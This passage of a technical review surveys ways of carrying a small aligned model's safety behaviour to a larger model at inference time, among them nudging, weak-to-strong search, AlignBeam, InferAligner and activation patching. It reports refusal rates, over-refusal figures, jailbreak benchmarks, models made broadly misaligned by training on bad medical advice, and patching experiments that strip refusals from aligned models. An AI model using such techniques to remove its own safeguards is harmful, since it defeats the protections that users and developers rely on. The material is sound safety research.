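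Fei and colleagues also gave the models harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the safety of the answers. The nudged models were about as safe as the directly tuned ones and much safer than the base models.

The donor usually supplied only about 10% of the tokens, mostly formatting or linking words, while the recipient supplied most of the facts and reasoning. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3 models and found that most insertions came early in the answer. Nudging can therefore resemble having the donor draft the opening.

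This division of labour works less well when post-training also teaches skills. Meta trained the Llama 3 chat models extensively in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On school arithmetic, the 70-billion-parameter base model guided by the 8-billion-parameter chat model scored 68.5%, while the chat model alone scored 73.3%. On a broad test of knowledge, the combination scored slightly higher than the chat model, at 66.2% to 64.9%. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) found that some newer pairs fail outright and that results tend to be worse when the small model supplies more than 20% of the tokens.

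### Choosing between the recipient's drafts

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, leave all the writing to the recipient. A small tuned model and its untuned counterpart act as judges. Their search keeps W partial answers at a time, tries K continuations of each, and works in chunks of L tokens:

1. The search starts with W copies of the prompt.
2. The recipient samples K chunks of L tokens for each copy, giving W × K candidates.
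3. The small models score each candidate's whole text so far. The score is its log-probability under the tuned model minus its log-probability under the untuned one.
4. The program keeps the W candidates with the highest scores.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until all W answers are complete, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

For example, with W = 4, K = 4 and L = 30, the recipient writes 16 chunks of 30 tokens in each round, and the program keeps four of them. If W = 1 and the chunks have no length limit, the procedure becomes best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete answers and picks the best.

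The score is the log-ratio that serves as a reward in emulated fine-tuning, but here it only ranks text and does not change any probabilities. Ranking longer chunks reduces the problem of judging each token in isolation. In the earlier example with A and B, the small pair favoured neither opening, although A could lead to the best answer. A chunk of two tokens includes what follows A. The large model writes "A, then the good token" 25% of the time, so four samples have a 68% chance of including it at least once, in which case the search will choose it. With 16 samples, the chance is 99%.

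For instruction-following, Zhou and colleagues used two existing pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The tuned model in the first pair, Zephyr, had a length-adjusted win rate of 13.2% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 when used alone. These are the win rates with that pair.

| Recipient | Alone | Best-of-N | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% |
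| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% |

Most of these recipients were already better than the donor, so a weak model can help choose between answers it could not have written. Best-of-N, with the same scores and number of candidates, achieved about half to nine-tenths of each gain. The search had a clearer advantage with the second pair. Best-of-N slightly lowered the score of Llama 3 8B Instruct, to 22.4%, while the search raised it to 26.0%.

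All five recipients had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment does not show that the search can align a base model. Zhou and colleagues did steer base models in two simpler tasks, writing positive film reviews and summarising online posts, using a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models to score candidate text. The search nearly matched direct fine-tuning in summarisation.

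Later results with base models are less consistent. In *W2S-AlignTree*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the same search on four base or lightly tuned models and four more fully tuned ones, with a pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama models as judges. The search made three of the eight models worse at following instructions according to one reward model, and two worse according to another. Their own method, which can return to promising branches that a simple search would have dropped, improved all eight under both reward models.

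### How is this different from weak-to-strong generalisation?

The similar names cause some confusion. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* calls Zhou and colleagues' search "weak-to-strong decoding", while Zhou and colleagues present it as an instance of weak-to-strong generalisation. That term comes from a 2023 OpenAI study, which tested whether a strong model could learn from a weaker model's supervision and outperform it. In that line of work, training changes the strong model's weights, so it no longer needs the weak one. In all three methods here, the recipient returns to its original behaviour without the donor.

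Training on a weak model's answers can also do lasting damage. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers cut Llama 3 8B Instruct's average score from 26.5 to 14.1. The paper proposes generating better training answers by contrasting weak models before and after alignment.

### One request, three methods

Suppose someone asks a large base model how to secretly read a partner's private messages. The details below are invented but follow each method's rules.

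With **Weak-to-Strong Decoding**, the donor drafts a refusal, followed by a numbered list of ways to raise concerns with the partner. The recipient assigns low probabilities to the first words of the refusal, so the donor keeps writing. Partway through the list, the wording becomes predictable, the recipient's average probability over six tokens passes 0.8, and the recipient writes the remaining items. If the donor had written only a one-sentence refusal, the recipient might have written nothing.

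With **nudging**, the recipient first predicts a word. Its most likely choice has a probability of 0.2, below the threshold of 0.4, so the donor supplies "I". The recipient's top probability for the next word is also below the threshold, so the donor adds "can't". The recipient then completes the sentence with "help you with that" and continues until its top probability falls below the threshold again, where the donor might add "Instead".

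With **weak-to-strong search**, the recipient writes 16 openings. Thirteen start to explain how to read the messages, and three refuse. The small tuned model gives the refusals a higher probability than its untuned counterpart does, so they rank first. The program keeps the three refusals and the best of the other openings, and the recipient extends all four.

The search can choose a refusal only if the recipient generates one. If the recipient refused in 5% of its samples, 16 openings would include at least one refusal 56% of the time, and four openings would do so only 19% of the time. When the small model drafts the opening, it can write a refusal even if the recipient rarely generates one.

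### What access do they need, and how fast are they?

| Method | What the recipient must provide | Models besides the recipient | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-Strong Decoding | Probabilities for a text it did not write, then a continuation | One small aligned model | 0.84 to 1.03 times the base model's time per token |
| Nudging | The probability of its top token, and continuations of a given text | One small aligned model | About 15% more time with stored computations |
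| Weak-to-strong search | Continuations of a given text | A small tuned model and its untuned version | W × K times as many tokens from the recipient, generated in parallel |

Having a small model write the opening of the answer can even save time. However, the timings come from only 20 prompts, and the researchers had not yet integrated the whole method with the software that operators commonly use for fast inference.

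Nudging is slower over a commercial interface, where each call must process the text again. The recipient writes 16 tokens at a time, and the program discards everything after the first uncertain one. In one test, this wasted between 48% and 76% of the recipient's tokens. Nudging still took only 286 seconds on a hundred arithmetic problems, compared with 5,330 seconds under the same conditions for proxy-tuning, which had to call all three models for every token.

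Weak-to-strong search needs no probabilities from the recipient, so it worked with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. For that model, Zhou and colleagues used 100-token chunks to make fewer calls and kept W and K at 2. The recipient still generated four times as much text as it returned.

### Why might a confident recipient never trigger the donor?

Nudging relies on the large model being uncertain wherever its behaviour needs to change. In the worked example for proxy-tuning, the large base model gave "Sure" a probability of 63%. That is above every threshold in Fei and colleagues' main experiments, so nudging would not replace "Sure". Even at a threshold of 0.5, nudging misses up to a fifth of the alignment-related positions. Missing one word rarely matters for formatting, but it can matter for a refusal, which often depends on the first few tokens.

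The problem may be worse when the recipient has been fine-tuned. Fei and colleagues argue that base models are unsure at these positions because they have seen no alignment data. But training a model to comply with requests also makes it confident about complying. *LLM Probability Concentration* found that alignment tuning narrows the range of likely next tokens, so a chat model whose refusals have weakened may cross the threshold less often than a base model.

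Research on other kinds of mistake also suggests that a model's uncertainty is an unreliable sign of error. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. It was only slightly higher in incorrect programs than in correct ones, and the two distributions overlapped substantially. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tried five ways to remove a chat model's confident factual errors without retraining, including a threshold on entropy, and none removed more than 8.3% of the errors. These studies concern wrong answers, not harmful ones, so they don't show how often nudging would miss a needed refusal.

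*How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) gives more direct evidence about safety. In models that reason at length before answering, entropy tended to be lower before passages where the model corrected itself, averaging 1.30 compared with 1.47 for other passages. The paper's method therefore inserts safety reminders when the model is confident, whereas nudging intervenes when the model is uncertain.

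Other triggers use information from the donor. In *CoGate* (2026), a model specialised in secure code intervenes only when its own confidence is high. Its interventions did more harm than good at a confidence threshold of 0.1 and made no difference above 0.9. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) tracks how often a small safety-tuned model and the recipient agree. It favours usefulness when they usually agree, as they do on harmless requests, and safety when they often disagree. Such a rule can detect that a recipient is starting to produce a harmful answer even when the recipient is confident, but the donor has to run throughout the answer.

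## Does guidance work between models with different vocabularies or training?

Proxy-tuning works only if every model scores the same list of tokens, so the donor must usually come from the recipient's own family. A specialised model may have no small aligned model in its family. Two recent methods let unrelated models guide each other, but it is still hard to predict which pairs will work well.

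### Why can't logits from different vocabularies be added?

*FedMKT* (2024) shows that Llama 2 splits the word "utilize" into "util" and "ize", while Bloom, an open multilingual model, has a single token for it. If both models predict "utilize" as the next word, Bloom gives a high score to the whole word and Llama 2 gives one to "util", so the high scores fall on different tokens.

The models also split words in different places. After Llama 2 writes "util", it scores endings such as "ize", but Bloom was trained with "utilize" as a single token and may predict badly from the middle of it. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* gives an example with OLMo 2 1B. The model gives " world" a probability of about 3% after "Hello", but gives the remaining "ld" only 0.05% after "Hello wor", because its tokenizer never splits "world" there.

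Tokens from different models are easier to match up in finished text than during generation. To compare activations across models, *SharedSAE* (2026) steps through each model's tokens until all the models have covered the same text, so "1989" in one model can line up with "198" and "9" in another. During generation, the next piece of text doesn't exist yet, so a method has to reconcile the models' predictions of what it will be.

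Vocabulary overlap depends on the pair of models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) measures it as the number of tokens two vocabularies share, divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap was 0.64 for Qwen and Llama models but only about 0.06 for Gemma and models from other families.

A common way to handle different vocabularies is to map each model's probabilities onto a combined vocabulary before averaging them, as *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes. Chan and colleagues note that much of this work relies on heuristics, and they instead convert their models to work on bytes.

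### Combining models byte by byte

Computers store text as bytes. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. Any two models that predict the next byte choose from the same 256 possible values, so they can be combined directly.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* introduces ByteSampler, a program that makes this conversion without retraining. ByteSampler lists the token sequences that the tokenizer could have produced for the text so far, allowing only the last token to run past the end. The model gives each sequence a probability, and the program adds up the probabilities of the sequences that continue with the same byte.

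Suppose the text so far ends in "util". With invented numbers, a model that uses whole-word tokens might have given "utilize" 6%, "utility" 1% and "utils" 1%. These are the words that fit the text, and they total 8%. The two that continue with "i" total 7%, so the probability that the next byte is "i" is 7/8, or about 88%. A model that treats "util" as a token might give "ize" 80%, "ity" 15% and "s" 5%, so its probability for "i" is 95%. Both models now predict the next byte, so proxy-tuning can add and subtract the logarithms of their probabilities.

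The researchers applied the proxy-tuning formula to Llama 3.1 8B, using OLMo 2 1B Instruct as the donor and subtracting its base version.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B Instruct (donor alone) | Llama with byte-level proxy-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate adjusted for length) | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| School arithmetic | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

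On arithmetic and general knowledge, the combination did far better than either model alone, so the large model's abilities clearly contributed. On open-ended instructions, it only matched the donor. Some of the improvement on the general knowledge test probably comes from better instruction-following, because the test asked for step-by-step reasoning without giving examples, and the base model scored 27.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers did not test refusals or compare the result with Meta's own tuned version of Llama.

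The main drawback is slower generation. Llama 3.1 8B alone took 13.7 seconds to write 512 bytes one at a time, compared with 2.85 seconds using ordinary tokens. Proxy-tuning needs predictions from two more models for every byte. It also rescales the probabilities at every byte instead of every token, so the error from not looking ahead can now arise within a word.

ByteSampler supports the tokenizers of many open models, including Llama 3, Qwen and OLMo, but not those of Gemma or Kimi K2. Special tokens, such as those that mark turns in a conversation, have no bytes. ByteSampler automatically matches the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, but the user has to match any others by hand.

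### Translating the donor's tokens

AlignBeam, which Chawla and colleagues designed specifically for safety, keeps the recipient's tokens and translates the donor's predictions into them. It guides only the first few tokens of an answer:

1. The donor and the recipient both read the request and predict the first token.
2. A program takes the donor's 50 most likely tokens, converts each to text, and encodes that text with the recipient's tokenizer.
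3. If the result is a single recipient token, the program gives it a score of α × (donor's probability) + (1 − α) × (recipient's probability). By default, α is 0.5. If the result is several tokens, the program drops it. For models from different families, this happens to about 12% of the donor's tokens.
4. The program rescales the scores and starts three candidate answers from the three best tokens.
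5. It repeats the blending for five more tokens in each candidate, always taking the best one.
6. The recipient finishes all three candidates alone. A small judge model rates their harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the program returns the safest.

Suppose the donor gives "I" 70%, "Sorry" 20% and "Sure" 5%, while the recipient gives them 10%, 2% and 60%. Blending gives scores of 40%, 11% and 32.5%. "I" scores highest, but one of the three candidates still begins with "Sure", and the judge may have to reject it.

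Unlike proxy-tuning, AlignBeam averages in the donor's whole prediction, including its weaker knowledge. This matters less because the blending stops after six tokens. The donor also has more influence than α suggests, because each of those six tokens must come from the donor's list, however small α is.

Chawla and colleagues used Qwen2.5 3B Instruct as the donor for five recipients. Three were specialists in medicine, finance and mathematics, and two were general base models. Only one recipient, Qwen3 8B, shares the donor's vocabulary. AdvBench and HarmBench contain mostly direct harmful requests, while those in WildJailbreak are hidden in longer stories or scenarios. The table gives refusal rates without and with AlignBeam.

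| Recipient | AdvBench | HarmBench (standard) | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama 3 8B | 40.2% → 91.7% | 16.8% → 78.4% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
| Finance Llama 3 8B | 29.6% → 94.8% | 23.4% → 79.6% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B Instruct | 11.2% → 80.6% | 12.6% → 63.5% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 17.5% → 94.4% | 15.0% → 79.6% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| Qwen3 8B base | 91.9% → 95.8% | 61.7% → 80.8% | 16.1% → 20.9% |
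| Average | 38.1% → 91.5% | 25.9% → 76.4% | 19.5% → 21.0% |

The method also worked with a much larger recipient. It raised the AdvBench refusals of Llama 3.1 70B from 16.4% to 87.3%.

The small gains on WildJailbreak show the limits of guiding only the first six tokens of an answer, because harmful content can come later. With six blended tokens, the mathematics model began its answers to direct requests with a refusal and then answered anyway. The researchers therefore used 20 blended tokens for that model, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

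AlignBeam can also make a recipient perform worse if it already refuses well. When Chawla and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the share of WildJailbreak answers that the benchmark's judge marked correct fell from 62.2% to 52.0%. For a version fine-tuned on wealth-management data, the share fell from 81.4% to 62.9%.

### How reliable are the refusal rates?

The refusal rates come from searching each answer for 22 phrases, including "I cannot", "sorry" and "illegal". This search misses polite refusals that use none of the phrases. When the researchers replaced the Qwen donor with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the search found refusals in only 7.1% of AdvBench answers, but the benchmark's judge rated 99.6% of the answers safe. The search can also count a harmful answer as a refusal if it contains one of the phrases.

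The average share of safe answers, as rated by the judges, rose from 66.5% to 97.2% on AdvBench and from 54.2% to 89.2% on HarmBench. These gains of 31 and 35 points are well below the 53 and 50 points measured by the phrase search. Chawla and colleagues prefer the phrase search because the judges count garbled text as safe. The phrase search is a better test of whether a model has learned to refuse, but a user may care more about how many harmful answers AlignBeam prevents.

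The finance model's lower refusal rate on WildJailbreak is harder to explain. The researchers attribute it to refusals that the phrase search missed. But the judge's score also fell, from 43.2% to 41.4%, so the model probably did not become safer on this test.

### Where do AlignBeam's gains come from?

Most of the gain comes from the first few tokens. The researchers varied the number of blended tokens for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, with α set to 0.85. Refusals on AdvBench rose from 17.5% to 30.4% when the donor influenced only the choice of starting tokens, and to 92.7% with three blended tokens. Blending twenty tokens raised them only to 97.3%, while refusals of difficult harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 32.4%.

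With six blended tokens, the refusal rate on AdvBench was 41.2% when the donor's weight, α, was 0.1, 81.0% at 0.25 and 94.4% at 0.5. Raising α to 0.75 brought no further gain.

The judge mainly reduces unnecessary refusals and does little to produce refusals. Without it, refusals rose from 40.0% to 46.4% on XSTest and rose slightly on AdvBench, from 94.4% to 97.9%. To save time, an operator can generate one candidate without a judge and keep about 80% of the safety gain.

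Chawla and colleagues measured the effect of the donor's alignment by replacing the donor with its base version. Refusals fell from 94.4% to 69.4% on AdvBench and from 79.6% to 52.1% on HarmBench, so alignment accounts for about 25 points. The rest of the gain is surprising, since a base model should have little alignment to transfer. They credit the search over several candidates, but refusals didn't fall when they removed the judge that chooses between them. A more likely explanation is that Qwen's base models have already learned to refuse, as the 91.9% AdvBench score of Qwen3 8B suggests.

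The donor's input also includes a two-line safety prompt. Removing this prompt lowered the HarmBench refusal rate from 80.2% to 66.5%. An instruction that a base model would not follow can therefore still affect the base model's output through a donor that does follow it.

A weak donor can make the recipient both less safe and more cautious. With a donor of the same size, Qwen2.5 7B refused 94.6% of HarmBench requests and 40.0% of XSTest prompts. With a 0.5-billion-parameter donor, it refused 70.7% and 78.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to how well each donor separates harmful from harmless requests, not to size. The experiment compared only two donors, so it can't separate these explanations.

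### What does AlignBeam cost the user?

For Llama 3.1 8B, AlignBeam raised refusals on XSTest from 5.6% to 40.0%. This increase probably overstates the harm to ordinary users, because the rate appears to cover all 450 prompts in the test, including 200 harmful requests that a model should refuse. Another run with the same main settings gave 24.4%, so the figure is also unstable.

Accuracy barely changed. The mathematics model's score on school arithmetic fell from 77.0% to 76.6%, and the medical model's exam score fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. But both tests used the faster mode, with one candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the donor, so they don't show how much the full safety setting would reduce accuracy. The medical model's score also started too low to fall much.

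The researchers compared AlignBeam with two simpler defences on the same Llama model. One is a Llama Guard filter that checks the request. The other starts every answer with "I cannot comply with that request because" and lets the recipient continue.

| Defence | AdvBench refusals | HarmBench refusals | Refusals of difficult harmless requests | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 1× |
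| Fixed refusal opening | 97.7% | 82.0% | 23.7% | 2.4–3.2× |
| Llama Guard filter | 99.4% | 98.2% | 34.5% | 4.1–6.0× |
| AlignBeam | 94.4% | 79.6% | 22.3% | 4.6–6.6× |

Llama Guard may be faster in practice than the table suggests, since the researchers timed it in a setup that generated three candidate answers.

The fixed opening matches AlignBeam more closely. It needs no donor, and its refusal rates are within about 3 points of AlignBeam's on all three tests. The recipient apparently still answers most harmless requests despite the opening, so the opening must leave room for an answer. These results suggest that any text that starts a refusal could give a base model much of AlignBeam's benefit.

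AlignBeam does better when compared with other methods that use a donor. Chawla and colleagues tested one of these, proxy-tuning, on Qwen2.5 7B with donors that share its vocabulary. With the 7-billion-parameter donor, HarmBench's judge rated 98.2% of answers safe under AlignBeam and 88.6% under proxy-tuning. With the 0.5-billion-parameter donor, the figures were 80.2% and 62.3%.

### Can anyone predict which pairs will work?

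Gan and colleagues tested nudging across nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and six benchmarks, with widely varying results. Small Qwen donors failed with larger Qwen recipients on every benchmark, while Llama and Gemma donors were about as successful with recipients from other families as with those from their own.

The choice of donor made a large difference to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. On its own, the model solved 11% of a sample of school arithmetic problems, compared with 27% with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen donor and 59% with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma donor. Meta's tuned version solved 87%. Qwen's vocabulary is much closer to Llama's than Gemma's is, so a similar vocabulary evidently doesn't ensure good guidance.

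A more direct test measured how often the donor's suggestion was among the recipient's 50 most likely tokens. This overlap did not correlate significantly with performance on any of the six benchmarks. But the test covered only nine pairs, so a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.67 to be significant, and a moderate one could have been missed.

The share of tokens that came from the donor was more informative. Pairs with a larger share tended to do worse on all six benchmarks, significantly so in arithmetic, truthfulness and XSTest. Gan and colleagues propose that one bad suggestion makes the recipient uncertain more often, which leads to more bad suggestions. In their example, a donor writes "+" where a calculation needs "−", and the answer stays wrong. Harder questions could also cause both the uncertainty and the mistakes.

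Limiting the amount of guidance did not help. Rejecting all suggestions once the donor had supplied 15% of the tokens lowered arithmetic scores for all four pairs tested. With Qwen guiding Gemma, the score fell from 54% to 46%. Heavy intervention therefore seems to be a symptom of a poor match. An operator can still use it as a warning, since about 100 prompts are enough to measure it.

### Does blending the two predictions help?

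Nudging always uses the donor's predicted word when the recipient's own prediction is uncertain. Gan and colleagues propose BlendIn, which averages the two models' predictions instead. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) also stresses the need to decide when and how to apply outside guidance.

BlendIn acts when the recipient's most likely token has a probability below 0.4. Let b be that probability and d the probability of the donor's most likely token. The weight on the donor is

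α = d / (b + d) + 0.1 × (recipient's probability for the donor's top token),

with a maximum of 1. Each token's blended probability is α times the donor's probability plus (1 − α) times the recipient's, and the program picks the highest. If the vocabularies differ, it uses only the tokens they share.

Suppose the donor gives "+" 45% and "−" 35%, while the recipient gives them 10% and 30%. The donor's weight is 0.45/0.75 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.61. The blended probability is about 31% for "+" and 33% for "−", so BlendIn writes "−". Nudging would have written the donor's "+".

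The rule works here because the donor was only slightly wrong. A donor that gave "+" a probability of 90% would have had a weight of about 0.76, easily enough for "+" to be chosen. BlendIn treats confidence as a sign of reliability, so it offers little protection against a donor that is confidently wrong.

The measured benefits are small. Gan and colleagues report that BlendIn improves on nudging by up to 50%, but these improvements come from samples of 100 questions. The 50% improvement was a rise from 10 correct answers to 15, and a 33% improvement was a rise from three to four. On the full tests, BlendIn raised scores for three of nine combinations of models and benchmarks by one or two percentage points, all within the margin of error, and left the other six unchanged.

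Some of the scores also conflict. With Llama guiding Gemma, nudging scored 10% on the XSTest sample and 90% on the full test, a difference far too large to come from sampling. With Qwen guiding Llama, BlendIn with its default settings scored 29% on the full arithmetic test in one comparison and 12% in another.

In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, the same researchers later tested BlendIn on models specialized in coding, mathematics and medicine. It left every specialist's safety score unchanged to two decimal places. They also found that general-purpose donors can suppress a specialist's signal to stop writing, another mismatch that vocabulary overlap would not reveal.

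## Can activation patching carry safe behaviour between related models?

The methods described so far change which tokens the recipient produces. An operator who has the recipient's weights can intervene earlier, in the activations the recipient uses to compute its logits. Researchers developed these interventions mainly to find out which parts of a model cause a behaviour, but the same interventions can transfer a behaviour from one model to another.

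### How does activation patching work?

Activation patching replaces some activations in one run of a model with activations from another run. In its standard form, both runs use the same model but different inputs. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, asked models whether statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France" were true. They then ran the false statement again with one activation copied from the run on the true statement. If the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the copied activation carried knowledge that the model used.

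Cross-model patching, which *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced, keeps the input the same and changes the model:

1. The donor reads the request, and a program records its activations at chosen layers and tokens.
2. The recipient reads the same request, and the program overwrites its activations at those places with the donor's.
3. The recipient's remaining layers process the result and predict the next token.
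4. The program adds that token to both models' text and repeats the steps.

If the recipient refuses a request it would otherwise have answered, the copied activations caused the refusal, because everything else stayed the same.

A steering vector is a simpler alternative. If h is the recipient's activation for some token and h* is the donor's, then copying and steering do the following:

copying: h becomes h*

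steering: h becomes h + αv

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes the usual way to steer refusal, which is to add a fixed direction v, scaled by α, at every token to make a model refuse and subtract it to make the model comply.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first for the topic and the second for caution. The recipient has (5, 1) and the donor has (3, 4). Copying the donor's activation gives (3, 4), so the recipient becomes more cautious but also takes on the donor's weaker representation of the topic. Adding a steering vector of (0, 3) instead gives (5, 4), which changes only the caution. Steering also avoids running the donor on every request.

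### Why must the models be related?

A fine-tuned model can often use the original model's activations directly, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Unrelated models have different dimensions and coordinate systems, so patching between them requires a learned map between their activations.

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) tested activation patching on six pairs of base and aligned models. They replaced all of an aligned model's activations at one layer with those of its base version, at every token. This is equivalent to running the base model's early layers followed by the aligned model's later ones. Five of the six combinations nearly always wrote coherent answers, although no one had trained the two halves to work together. The sixth, Llama 2 7B, gave degenerate answers about half the time.

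The combined models also behaved more like the base models. Refusals of harmful requests fell steadily as the researchers made the switch at later layers, almost to zero for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Removing half of the difference in refusals required switching about 31% of the way through those two models and about 88% of the way through a version of Tulu 3.

Control experiments with Llama 2 7B show that the content of the activations matters. Copying activations at layer 10 cut the refusal rate to 28%, while random noise of the same size left it at 98%. Activations from unrelated text produced gibberish.

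These experiments removed refusals, but the same operation can also restore safe behaviour. Sharma and Trivedi took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice. That training had also made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Copying activations from the original model into the trained one at layer 20 cut the share of misaligned answers to those questions from 35.6% to 5.0%.

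The copying also undid part of the medical training, raising the quality of the model's medical advice to 58.3 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for the original model. That helped here, but a recipient with useful medical skills could lose some of them.

### How does InferAligner use a donor's activations?

InferAligner avoids this problem by adding a vector instead of copying, and by adding it only when a request seems harmful. Wang and colleagues compute the vector from the donor's activations at the last token of 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts. For each layer, the calculation is

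v = (average for harmful prompts) − (average for harmless prompts)

They then divide v by its length to get d, a difference-of-means steering vector of length 1. Averaging should cancel most of what is specific to each prompt and leave what separates the two groups.

They repeat the calculation on the recipient to get a second direction, s, which serves only to detect harmful requests. If a is the recipient's activation at the last token of a new request, the gate g is

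g = 1 if a · s + b > 0, and g = 0 otherwise.

The product a · s measures how far the activation lies along the harmful direction. The number b sets the boundary halfway between the averages of the two groups. If harmful prompts averaged 6 and harmless ones averaged 2, for example, b would be −4, and a request that measured 5 would open the gate. The recipient's activations at the chosen layers then become

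h + α g d.

When g is 0, the recipient runs exactly as before. For most models, the researchers set α to 4 and applied the vector to the middle and later layers.

The main recipients were versions of Llama 2 7B that the researchers had tuned for finance, medicine and mathematics. The donor was Llama 2's chat version. The jailbreak test disguised harmful requests with ten kinds of deceptive prompt, such as role play. The table gives results with and without the donor's vector.

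| Recipient | Harmful answers to direct requests | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 38.4% → 0.0% | 48.2% → 0.2% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Medicine | 31.6% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 0.0% | 42.7% → 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 36.8% → 0.0% | 42.2% → 0.0% | 39.0% → 39.0% |

Task accuracy stayed the same, probably because the gate rarely or never opened on these questions. But none of the tasks included harmless requests that look harmful, so the experiment provides little evidence about over-refusal. The safety figures may also be optimistic, because the prompts used to build the vectors came from the same dataset as the test requests, and the researchers chose α using about 10% of the test set.

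Tuning the chat model itself on the specialist data is a strong alternative. When Wang and colleagues did this, the model gave harmful answers to at most 0.7% of direct requests and 2.6% of jailbreaks, though accuracy in medicine and mathematics was about two percentage points lower. An operator who has already tuned a base model may still prefer the vector, since it requires no further training.

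The vector also works after more extensive changes to a model. LLaVA descends from Llama 2 but processes images as well as text. When given the vector from Llama 2's chat version, it refused all 100 harmful requests in a test that combined images and text. The method also worked with Qwen and InternLM models, with each family's own chat model as the donor.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the donor is necessary by steering each specialist model with its own harmful-minus-harmless direction. Adding this direction did little to reduce harmful answers, and subtracting it produced vague or irrelevant ones, whereas the donor's direction produced clear refusals.

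However, the researchers suggest a version for cases where no donor exists, which returns a standard refusal whenever the gate opens. They expect it to be about as safe, though it would not explain its refusals. The gate uses only the recipient's activations, so much of InferAligner's safety may come from detection that needs no donor.

### Can a small set of neurons carry safety?

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) copied activations more selectively, using only the neurons that changed most during safety training. A neuron here is one unit in a layer's feed-forward part. It produces one number for each token, which determines how much of a fixed vector the layer adds to that token's activation. Llama 2 7B has about 352,000 such neurons.

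The researchers trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models on ordinary conversations, then used direct preference optimisation to make a safer version of each. Both versions read the same prompts and answers. For each neuron, the researchers calculated

change score = √(average of (activation in the safer model − activation in the earlier model)²).

They called the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons "safety neurons". They then copied these neurons' activations from the safer model into either the conversation-tuned model or the original base model, updating them at every token as that model wrote its answer.

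A separate model scored how harmful the answers were. Based on those scores, the table shows how much of the safety gap between recipient and donor the copying closed on two sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Share of neurons copied | Tuned recipient, BeaverTails | Tuned recipient, HarmBench | Base recipient, BeaverTails | Base recipient, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.7% | 102% | 81% | 67% | 67% |
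| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | 97% | 82% | 66% | 132% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.9% | 81% | 71% | 63% | 46% |

A figure above 100% means the recipient became safer than the donor. Chen and colleagues report that tuned recipients recovered over 90% of the donor's safety. They seem to have compared the final scores directly, which credits the method with safety the recipient already had. On BeaverTails, where lower scores are safer, Gemma went from −8.2 to −12.6, and the donor scored −13.6.

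The choice of neurons matters. Copying 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect on safety. When the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, they found almost the same safety neurons each time. Copying did little harm to the models' ability to predict ordinary text.

The training method probably made copying easier. It only multiplied neuron activations by learned factors and left the original weights unchanged, so each neuron kept its meaning. Developers usually update all of a model's weights, and Chen and colleagues don't know how that would affect the result.

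The share of neurons identified as safety neurons also depends on the detection method. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a different one in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* and estimated that less than 1% of neurons are safety neurons.

Copying activations from a safer model can make a model less helpful. Chen and colleagues trained separate models for safety and for helpfulness, and about 15,000 of the neurons that changed most were the same in both. Copying those neurons' activations from the safety model into the helpfulness model made it safer but less helpful, and copying in the other direction did the reverse. Safety and helpfulness seem to require different activations from the same neurons.

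### Can the donor read the request and the recipient write the answer?

A language model stores a key vector and a value vector for every token at each attention layer, so that it doesn't have to process the text again for each new token. In a standard model, earlier tokens can affect later ones only through this store, called the KV cache. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had a fine-tuned version of a model read the prompt, then gave its cache to the original model, which wrote the answer.

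One study fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks. Answering in German, refusing every request and some harmful tendencies mostly passed to the untuned model through the cache. Task skills, such as extracting data from text, mostly did not. Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, such as those marking the end of the user's message.

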